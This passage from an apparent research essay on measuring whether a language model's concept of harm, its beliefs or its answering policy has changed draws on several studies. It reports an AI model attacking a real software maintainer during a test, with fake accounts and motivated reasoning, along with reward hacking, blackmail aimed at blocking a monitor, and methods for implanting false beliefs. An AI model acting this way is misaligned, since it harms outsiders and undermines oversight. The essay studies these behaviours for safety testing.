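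The results of the second task count against the idea that the inverted-persona models have a different concept of harm, on which their own answers are harmless. Such a concept would explain why they call themselves harmless. But if the model trained on insecure code did not distinguish harmful from harmless answers, it would have no reason to disown the harmful ones and claim the others. It seems able to tell them apart in roughly the usual way, and always identifies itself with the harmless ones. The descriptions of the two systems also consisted largely of specific conduct, such as whether the system challenges gender stereotypes, so a new sense of "harmful" would not have been enough to make a model choose wrongly.

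These models may have a false belief about how they behave, or they may have kept the original model's policy for talking about itself. The study can't show which explanation is correct. Even the coherent-persona models don't need insight to describe themselves correctly. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to act as a malicious character would describe itself as malicious for the same reason that it gives malicious advice.

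Another of their experiments changed models' self-descriptions with little effect on behavior. They first trained the Qwen model on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice did, but gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate.

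### Rating other models' answers

A model's self-descriptions depend on both its concept of harm and its beliefs about itself. Its ratings of other models' answers come closer to isolating the concept, and Weckauff and colleagues collected these too. Each of the six versions rated the other versions' answers from 1 (entirely harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), using a written description of each score. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a separate judge model.

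All six versions rated harmless answers as too harmful and harmful answers as not harmful enough. This could mean that training on bad examples weakened their concept of harm. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model with a malicious character might treat harmful advice as normal and harmless advice as odd. But they also warn that the pattern could be regression to the mean, in which imprecise ratings tend to fall closer to the middle than the scores they are meant to match.

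Errors at the two ends of a 1-to-5 scale go in opposite directions almost automatically, because any error on an answer that should score 1 must be too high and any error on an answer that should score 5 must be too low. A rater who gives everything a 3 will be wrong by +2 on the most harmless answers and by −2 on the most harmful ones. The version trained on risky financial advice had a median error of about +2 on the most harmless answers, so it did no better on those than such a rater.

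The ratings don't show whether the models' concept of harm changed. Only the fine-tuned versions rated the answers, and ratings by the original Qwen model would have shown how much of the pattern came from the fine-tuning. It would also help to know how often each version gave the more harmful of two answers the higher rating. If a version ranks answers as the original model does and differs only in avoiding extreme scores, its concept of harm probably hasn't changed. The coherent- and inverted-persona models made similar errors when they predicted scores for their own answers, so these errors can't explain why only one group called itself misaligned.

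Other evidence suggests that a model's output can change while what it recognizes stays the same. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled at most about one in 100,000 parameters in several openly available models. The models then produced far less harmful text but could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was dangerous about them. In a separate experiment, disabling such parameters before training on bad examples reduced emergent misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behavior in the examples.

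This shows that a model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful text and still be able to judge such text. It doesn't show that a model that gains harmful behavior also keeps its judgment, though the way the insecure-code model sorted its own answers suggests that it can. Testers still have to ask a model for its verdicts on described cases, whatever it has started or stopped writing.

### An attack the model called harmful

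In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, but the test gave it access to the real internet. In the worst case that AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

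During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They gave the model the edited summary and either let it continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

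After an average of about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct answers give no sign of an unusual concept of harm. As an ordinary speaker would, the model applied "harm" to an attack on a real person, and did so more often as the evidence that the person was real grew stronger. A tester who saw only the attacks might have concluded that the model's concept of harm didn't cover outsiders.

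An inferentialist could object that the concept is still defective, because a model that calls an attack harmful and attacks anyway seems not to infer a reason against attacking. But people also do things they know are harmful, such as smoking, and we don't suppose they mean something else by "harmful".

The model's excuses also suggest that it connected harm with reasons. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid arguments that he was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in this and other models, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If harm to a real person had been irrelevant to the model, it would have had no use for that conclusion.

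Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model was probably motivated to complete the task. They suggest that its beliefs about the maintainer may have been distorted while it worked. If so, the two situations differed in the model's beliefs as much as in its policy. But only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model, involved any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

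Harm may also have had little effect on the model's decisions even when the model considered it. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it didn't try, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5, which tried in only 1% of runs, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

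Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the recreated incident frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it suggested more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to other settings.

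These experiments all involve hacking tasks, and they compare one model in two situations, so they don't show whether any model's concept or belief changed over time. But they show that two versions of a model could give identical verdicts on harm and act very differently. A tester can check for this by putting some of the clear cases into tasks. For example, after asking whether a review that makes the author ill does harm, the tester can ask the model to edit such a review and see whether it softens anything.

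### What measurements inside the model add

If a model's answers, self-descriptions and actions can disagree, a natural next step is to look inside the model for the concept itself. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that such a search can easily find something else. Researchers often look for a model's moral components by giving it prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and checking which parts of the model affect whether it continues with "justified" or "wrong". But a part could affect the continuation because the prompt has moral content, because the prompt asks for a judgment of any kind, or because it contains the word "morally".

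To separate these, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, and five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child, and in a pair about prudence, someone inspects or forgets a tent before a camping trip. Other pairs concerned etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, and some described only how good a thing or situation was. The researchers showed the 227 pairs that passed the raters' check to 14 openly available models, with and without the word "morally".

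They studied attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier words. For each pair, they copied a head's output from the better version, such as comforting, into the model's processing of the worse one and measured the effect on its answer. Let e(i, h) be the effect of head h on pair i. The head's share of the total is then

share(i, h) = |e(i, h)| / Σ |e(i, h′)|,

where the sum runs over all heads h′ in the model. Earlier, using other prompts, they had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed to be moral ones. They now divided the average share of these heads on moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. A ratio well above 1 would have meant that the heads specialize in morality. It was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so the models seem to judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the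 same machinery.

They also examined features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. Many features that had seemed moral were responding to the word "morally". In one small Llama model, 91 of these features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the neutral prompts ended in "morally", the average rose to 0.096. When the moral prompts ended in "typically" instead, it fell to 0.007.

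The models still distinguished morality from other standards. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of" after a phrase, all 14 gave the human raters' chosen standard the highest probability in 81% to 92% of cases. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may be organized differently.

A supposed "harm" feature may really detect the word "harm". If the feature responds more strongly in the later version, the model may just have seen the word more often in training. The tester should measure the feature on the same cases with and without the word. Shared machinery is also a reason to test neighboring value terms. If verdicts on "rude" and "unwise" have shifted along with those on "harmful", the cause may be a general change in how the model evaluates things.

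Weckauff and colleagues also examined whether harmful behavior and self-assessment were connected inside their Qwen models. They represented the difference between harmful and harmless answers as one direction in the model's internal activity, and the difference between calling itself misaligned and aligned as another. The two directions were almost at right angles, but so are almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The angle also can't explain why some models acted badly but described themselves well, because it was much the same in the coherent-persona models, whose behavior and self-descriptions agreed.

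A more useful way to compare versions might be to adapt the method Dies and colleagues used for true and false statements. The tester would train a simple classifier on the earlier version's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless events, then apply it to the later version. Suppose the later version labels an hour's sulk over chess as harm, but the classifier still groups the sulk with harmless events. This would suggest that only the model's answer has changed, not how it represents the case, as one would expect from an answering policy. But the classifier could easily be tracking the wrong thing, such as how much physical injury a description mentions, and fine-tuning may have rearranged the internal activity enough to make the classifier unreliable. Before relying on it, the tester should check that it still sorts the broken arm and the friendly greeting correctly in the later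 version.

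## What happened when researchers implanted a value belief and tested for it?

When a model's verdict changes by accident, testers can only infer the cause. But researchers who try to change a belief know what change they intended, so they can check whether tests for belief detect it. They usually use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true, so that the model acts as if it believed the claim.

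### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact they followed the same steps:

1. Describe in several paragraphs a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
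2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for individual documents of each kind.
3. Have it write about 40,000 documents, criticize them and revise them.
4. Put the same short marker at the top of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.
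5. Train the model to predict the text of the documents, as in its original training.

None of this training uses chats, so the model doesn't just learn a set reply to a user's question. Training on many kinds of document worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way, which they call belief depth. They measured it in three ways:

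- **Use in related tasks.** They asked the model to program a smart oven, for example, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the implanted claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal resemblance to known truths.** They trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activity, and checked how it classified the implanted claim.

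The results depended on how plausible the claim was. The model used and defended most claims about recent events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, and most subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the untrained model assigned to the false answer predicted most measures of success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6.

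The classifier labeled most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter classifiers to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. These caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. Catching a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the classifier may be responding to some quirk of the generated documents.

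Resistance to challenge is an ambiguous sign of belief because, under the evidence test, a belief should weaken when the reasons for it weaken. The fairest comparison is between the implanted claim and an equally well-supported claim from the model's original training. About the same arguments should make the model give up either one.

A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can also pass tests for belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes a Llama model that was prompted to pretend to believe a false claim about honey spoiling. It scored 100% on all four measures from an earlier study of synthetic document finetuning, and nearly as high when further instructions encouraged doubt. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend. Their model did well on plain questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning, while models trained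 on documents mostly kept affirming the implanted claims. Whether a challenge exposes pretending therefore seems to depend on how both the challenge and the instruction to pretend are worded.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Training on documents can implant a claim even when the documents say it is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) generated reports of six invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences before and after each report warning that the story was false. Training a large Qwen model on these documents raised its average rate of belief from 2.5% to 88.6%, close to the 92.4% it reached without the warnings. When the model read the same documents in a prompt instead, the rate was 15.3%.

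The 73-percentage-point difference shows why the evidence test needs its control claims, such as the one about glue and rashes. Nothing suggests that "won" or "gold medal" changed meaning.

Belief depended heavily on where the denial appeared. When documents put the denial in the sentence itself, saying that Sheeran did not win, belief was at most 7% for the two claims tested.

### Teaching a model that cheating is aligned

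Slocum and colleagues implanted only facts, and they list normative beliefs among the things future work may need to implant. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) came closer to a value belief by trying to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test without doing the task, and being aligned roughly means acting as the model's developers intend.

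In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this broader misalignment, though the models still learned to hack. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could protect a model in the same way before such training began.

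Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents describing a world in which AI developers welcome reward hacking because it helps them find and fix flaws. One is a magazine article dated 2035. It begins with a real example, an AI system that drove a boat in circles to collect bonus points instead of racing, and then describes how researchers came to value systems that find loopholes and report them. The article cites invented projects at AI companies and an invented safety study. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones.

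The trained model expressed the implanted view more often than the original Llama did on all eleven behavioral tests. It approved of reward hacking when asked for an opinion, applied the view in related tasks and kept to it more often when challenged. It also judged examples of hacked code more favorably, whether they were presented as its own work or another model's. One question described an AI system that finds a scoring loophole in a racing game and reports it to its developers. The model chose the option describing this as valuable aligned behavior over the one describing it as misaligned but honest.

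Jose and Stastny then trained models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The prompt described two ways to cheat, either ending the program before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, with or without the documents.

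Jose and Stastny measured broader misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct or blackmail someone to block a monitoring system. The five training runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while the four with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and averaged higher on each of the ten scores. The documents therefore didn't prevent misalignment, and the models trained on them ended up more misaligned. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

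Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons Jose and Stastny can't fully explain. Critics have called scenarios of this kind unrealistic. With that scenario excluded, the score rose during training from 0.298 to 0.432 with the documents, but only from 0.265 to 0.298 without them. On this measure, there was little misalignment to prevent, and the documents seem to have made the model more prone to it.

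Extra practice at hacking probably doesn't explain this. The models trained on the documents learned to hack sooner, but their misalignment stopped rising once they were hacking nearly every time.

### A new association did carry over

A control experiment shows that documents can steer what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny generated another 19,000 documents, this time claiming that AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. One was a museum label reporting an invented correlation of 0.89 between the two traits. Llama gave many more consequentialist reasons on a set of moral questions only after training on both the documents and reward hacking.

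Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. The original Llama had no strong link between hacking and consequentialism, whereas its first training probably included much text linking hacking with misalignment. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and they say that more documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might work better. The two experiments also differ in more than the age of the association, since giving a consequentialist answer is a fairly specific habit, while broad misalignment covers many kinds of behavior.

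### Did "aligned" change its meaning?

The documents changed the model's verdict on whether reward hacking is aligned. If they changed its concept, "aligned" now covers exploiting a test even when developers don't want the model to do so. If they changed its belief, "aligned" still means acting as developers intend, but the model now believes that they welcome hacking. If they changed only its answering policy, it learned to speak well of hacking and nothing more. These explanations predict different answers:

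| Question | Changed concept | Changed belief | Changed answering policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers welcome reward hacking? | No | Yes | Probably yes |
| Is a hack aligned if developers forbade it and learned nothing from it? | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| Is hacking aligned if the reports of its benefits were invented? | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| Does learning to hack make the model misbehave elsewhere? | Probably as much as before | Less than before | As much as before |

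The prediction about misbehavior depends on what the model believes developers want. A model that only uses "aligned" more broadly still believes that hacking goes against developers' wishes, so learning to hack means learning to act against them, whereas a model that believes developers welcome hacking would be learning to help them.

A changed concept can't account for all the results. Jose and Stastny gave the model hacked code and asked, among other things, how its developers would react and whether its creators would be proud. Overall, its answers were more favorable than the original Llama's. They also asked factual questions, such as whether a professional body had published a standard for this kind of testing. A broader sense of "aligned" wouldn't change what the model says about developers' reactions or published standards.

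The later misalignment is evidence against a changed belief, but it doesn't fit the other explanations well either. If the documents had only changed what the model said or what it called "aligned", the misalignment should have been about as bad as it was without them, but it was worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment while praising hacking. This is plausible because the magazine article mentions threats, exploits and misalignment throughout. *Negation Neglect* only partly supports this explanation, because its models mostly learned a denial correctly when it was in the same sentence as the claim.

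The model may also have believed the documents without applying them to the hacks it learned. The magazine article praises systems that find loopholes and tell their developers, but the training rewarded code that passed a test by cheating, whether or not the model reported the flaw. A model that believed the article could have concluded that an aligned system would avoid silent cheating. By contrast, one of the inoculation prompts asked the model to hack in that training run and explained how this would help. The model's approval of the hacked code is some evidence against this explanation, but like the self-descriptions of misaligned models, it may not match what guides the model's behavior.

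More data could narrow down the explanation. The study doesn't report how the model judged a hack that developers had forbidden, or how it judged hacking after learning that particular reports of hacking's benefits were invented. In the closest test, the prompt said only that the model's recent training had included something false. It would also help to know whether the model still described blackmail and other clear cases as misaligned, and whether it still approved of hacking after the reinforcement learning. For now, the most likely explanation is that the documents implanted both some claims about the AI industry and a habit of praising reward hacking, without removing the older connection between hacking and bad conduct.

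### Later training as a test of belief

The experiment suggests a further test, which is to see how a model generalizes from later training. For harsh reviews, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Train one copy of a model on documents claiming that harsh reviews cause lasting illness, and another on similar documents claiming that they don't.
2. Confirm that the two copies give different answers about illness.
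3. Train both to write harsh reviews, without mentioning illness.
4. Compare how they behave in situations that have nothing to do with reviews.

If the first copy believes the documents, it has learned to do something that it thinks makes people ill, so it may become more willing to harm people in other ways. If it has only learned to say that reviews cause illness, the two copies should behave about the same. This test lets the tester avoid relying on what the model says about the belief.

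Documents with opposite claims would help separate the effect of the claim from that of its topic, but Jose and Stastny did not use them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. One set of documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing a coding task.

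A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets made the early version break the promise less often than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. A researcher who had used only one set could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the belief.

The results also show that implanted beliefs can strongly affect a model's behavior, at least when they concern something the model is disposed to act on. The early version may have believed the documents as firmly as the late one but cared less about the grader. So an implanted belief that has little effect on behavior isn't necessarily shallow.

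Later training can also outweigh the effect of the documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, and then trained them to reason. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or tasks. If two copies behave alike in a test, the model may never have held the belief, or later training may have outweighed it.

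A difference between the copies would be easier to interpret, but it could come from an association without a belief. In the control experiment, the model may have believed that AI systems that hack are consequentialists, and adopted the matching view when it learned to hack. Alternatively, repetition may have linked hacking with consequentialist language, which would produce the same outcome. The test also provides little evidence about concepts, because a model whose word "harm" had widened to cover hurt feelings might also change when it learned to write harsh reviews.

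Finally, good behavior after training may be limited to certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained with inoculation prompting can seem aligned in standard tests but misbehave broadly when a prompt contains cues from their training. Inoculation prompting may therefore have worked less well in Jose and Stastny's experiment than it appears from their scores. Testers should include cues from training in their prompts when comparing two copies.

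### Beliefs set by a prompt

Implanting each belief through a separate round of training is slow. Stating the claim in the prompt is much quicker, but Slocum and colleagues found that models prompted this way often gave the claim up when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a labeled part of the prompt stated the false fact. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt.

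Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that follow the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model's answers sometimes followed a stated fact too, but they almost always cited the prompt as its source.

On some indirect questions, the new method did nearly as well as training a separate model on each fact. It was weaker when a user pushed back or when a question assumed the real fact. However, the model stayed better at telling real people and places from fictional ones.

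Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behavior alone can't show whether a model believes a fact or is just going along with it, so they also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. With a false fact in the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model's activity. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the fact, although the tool could miss a rejection that takes another form.

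A tester could run the evidence test on a model like this by adding or removing one line in the prompt that claims harsh reviews cause illness. Sutradhar and Roger tested only factual claims, so it is still unclear whether a line such as "Reward hacking is aligned" would change a belief, a concept or just the model's answers.

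## How should mixed results be read?

The clear-case, evidence and paraphrase tests may point to different explanations when run on the same model. No published study appears to have run all three on one model, so nobody knows how often this happens. But the weaknesses of each test give some idea of how to read each combination of results.

### Eight combinations of results

If each of the three tests has two possible outcomes, there are eight combinations. In the table below, clear cases have "shifted" if the verdicts and the matching inferences changed together, and by more than they change when the tester repeats or rewords the questions. The verdict on harsh reviews "follows" the evidence if it weakens when the tester reports that the studies were fraudulent. The later version of the model "rejects" the old paraphrase of "harms", which is "sets back someone's interests", if it accepts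 that paraphrase much less often than the earlier version did.

| Clear cases | Evidence | Old paraphrase | Favored explanation | Still possible | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | No effect | Rejects | Changed concept | A broad policy of saying "harm" when feelings are hurt | Put the clear cases into tasks and new formats |
| Unchanged | Follows | Accepts | Changed belief | The model gave in to the tester | Insist without giving evidence |
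| Unchanged | No effect | Accepts | Changed answering policy | A belief that resists evidence | Ask how many days of work authors miss after a harsh review |
| Unchanged | No effect | Rejects | Changed answering policy | A concept that widened only for borderline cases | Use a graded series of hurt feelings |
| Unchanged | Follows | Rejects | Changed belief | A slightly wider concept as well | Check "brother" and "male sibling", then use graded cases |
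| Shifted | Follows | Rejects | A new concept adopted because of the evidence | A changed concept and a changed belief | Withdraw the evidence and recheck the clear cases |
| Shifted | Follows | Accepts | A changed belief about hurt feelings in general | A new concept, with "interests" widened too | Ask whether an hour's sulk makes people ill |
| Shifted | No effect | Accepts | Changed concept, with "interests" widened too | A stubborn belief that all hurt feelings cause illness | Try "injures someone, makes them ill or costs them money" |

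A changed belief can produce the result in the seventh row, even though the clear-case test was meant to detect changed concepts. A model that has become convinced that hurt feelings damage people's health may assume that the chess game led to an illness, although the description rules one out. Its verdict on the sulk then rises along with its verdict on reviews, and both fall when it learns that the studies were fraudulent.

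"Favored" here means more likely when the tester has no other information. If the tester learns from the developer's records that the later version was trained on thousands of cautious replies and no documents about reviews, a changed answering policy becomes more likely in every row.

### One mixed result in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a mixed result favors one explanation. The probability of an explanation given the results is proportional to its prior probability, which is how likely it was before the tests, multiplied by the probability of getting those results if it is true:

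P(explanation | results) = P(explanation) × P(results | explanation) / Σ P(other) × P(results | other),

where the sum runs over all the explanations, including the one in question.

Suppose clear cases are unchanged, evidence has no effect and the later version rejects the old paraphrase, as in the fourth row. The three explanations are equally likely beforehand, and the probabilities of each result are invented:

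| | Changed concept | Changed belief | Changed answering policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases unchanged | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Evidence has no effect | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Old paraphrase rejected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.224 |
| Probability after the tests | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.372, gives the last row. A changed answering policy comes out twice as likely as a changed concept. The evidence test does not separate these two, since its result has a probability of 0.7 under both. The clear-case result favors a changed policy by four to one, but the paraphrase result favors a changed concept by two to one.

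Reasonable people could choose other numbers, and some of them change the conclusion:

- If a changed concept was twice as likely beforehand as each of the others, it ends up level with a changed policy, at 0.46 each.
- If the clear cases are so well chosen that only 5% of changed concepts leave them all unchanged, a changed concept falls to 0.10 and a changed policy rises to 0.78.
- If a model with a changed policy rejects the old paraphrase only 10% of the time, a changed concept leads by 0.55 to 0.27.

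The 0.4 for rejecting the old paraphrase is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because models may reject definitions of a disputed word for many reasons. Running the follow-up in the table is more useful than arguing about the estimate. Suppose the tester tries cases of hurt feelings that last from an hour to six months, and the later version starts using "harm" at a much shorter duration than the earlier version did. If the chance of this result is 0.9 for a changed concept, 0.1 for a changed belief and 0.2 for a changed policy, the probability of a changed concept rises from 0.30 to 0.68.

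### When the tests err together

Multiplying the numbers in each column assumes that, under each explanation, the test results are independent. This is doubtful because the same model answers all the questions. Suppose training has also made the later version reluctant to accept anything a tester proposes. It will dismiss the report of fraud and reject the old paraphrase. A tester who multiplies 0.2 by 0.2 counts this one habit as two separate pieces of evidence against a changed belief.

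Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine imperfect tests for a disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes a correction that adds a covariance term. For results A and B, under any one explanation,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + cov(A, B).

If a belief has changed, the probability that evidence has no effect and the model also rejects the old paraphrase is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, assuming the two results are independent. With a covariance of 0.08, the probability is 0.12. If we add 0.08 for the other explanations too and multiply by the clear-case numbers as before, we get 0.24 for a changed concept, 0.21 for a changed belief and 0.55 for a changed policy. With the same test results, a changed belief is now about twice as likely as it was under independence.

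The error can be much larger with more tests. Keter, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, used six imperfect tests to estimate how common tuberculosis was among 4,976 people in rural South Africa. Assuming that the tests erred independently gave an estimate of 18.6%, which they considered unrealistic, while allowing the tests to err together gave 1.1%. Two of the tests were versions of the same software reading the same chest X-rays, and damage from other lung diseases could mislead both versions and the radiologist.

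To fix their estimate, Keter and colleagues had to allow for dependence between the tests among people without tuberculosis as well as among those with it. Similarly, a tester who suspects a changed concept needs to know how often the tests err together in models whose concept has not changed. This requires extra data, because the tester can't work out both what changed and how the tests depend on each other from one model's results.

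### Too little data, a mixture, or no fact of the matter

Probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 may reflect a shortage of data. Signs of a shortage are that the probabilities change a lot when the tester adds cases, or that copies trained on the same documents in a different order give different results. More questions should then settle the matter, but only if the answers are independent. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had Claude Sonnet 5 label 600 short claims as fake news or not, in twelve batches of 50. The model tended to give a whole batch the same label, and when they ran one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". The 600 labels therefore gave about as much information as twelve independent labels.

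A model's concept and its belief can also both change. Suppose the training documents report that harsh reviews cause illness and also repeatedly call hurt feelings "harm". The later version's confidence that a harsh review harms its author is 0.90. After the report of fraud, it falls to 0.55 and stays there however often the tester repeats the test, and the model calls the sulk over chess "harm" 60% of the time. A changed belief explains the fall, and a partly widened concept explains why confidence didn't return to 0.10. More data would make these figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to the results expected if only the concept or only the belief had changed.

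A method for studying beliefs in language models suggests a more formal check. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They put each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, a recommendation and a bet. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no answer to question j, their formula is

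logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted to the question. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Using two numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

A tester could apply this idea to copies of a model saved at different points in training. One number for each copy might represent how firmly it believes that reviews cause illness, and another how widely it applies "harm". If two numbers predict held-back answers clearly better than one, there is probably a mixture of both changes. If one number predicts the answers just as well, there could still be a mixture, because both changes may have grown at the same pace during training.

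Finally, there may be no fact about which change occurred. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe someone who arrives at the office and realizes that he has left his keycard at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. They connect this with Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Similarly, a model might treat undiscovered deception as harmful without there being any fact about whether it has a new concept of harm or a new moral belief.

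One sign of this would be that the results are stable and plentiful, but "changed concept" and "changed belief" predict them equally well, as well as the results of every follow-up the tester can think of. Another would be that neither description predicts anything. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a single number predicted the answers of less capable models much less well. Such a model may not have had a settled concept or belief to begin with.

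Testers should be slow to reach this conclusion, since too narrow a set of follow-up tests produces the same signs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to a model mean it literally and believe there is a fact about how confident it is. This is a claim about what scientists mean, so it doesn't prove that such facts exist. But anyone who reports that a model's confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.55 already accepts that there are some facts about its beliefs, and needs a reason to deny that there is also a fact about whether its concept or its belief changed.

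### Models with a known change

The probabilities in the worked example were invented, but a tester could measure them using control models, which are deliberately altered copies of the earlier version. The tester teaches one group of copies a new definition of "harm" that includes hurt feelings. A second group is trained on documents saying that harsh reviews cause lasting illness, and a third learns only to answer cautiously about reviews. The tester then runs all three tests on every copy.

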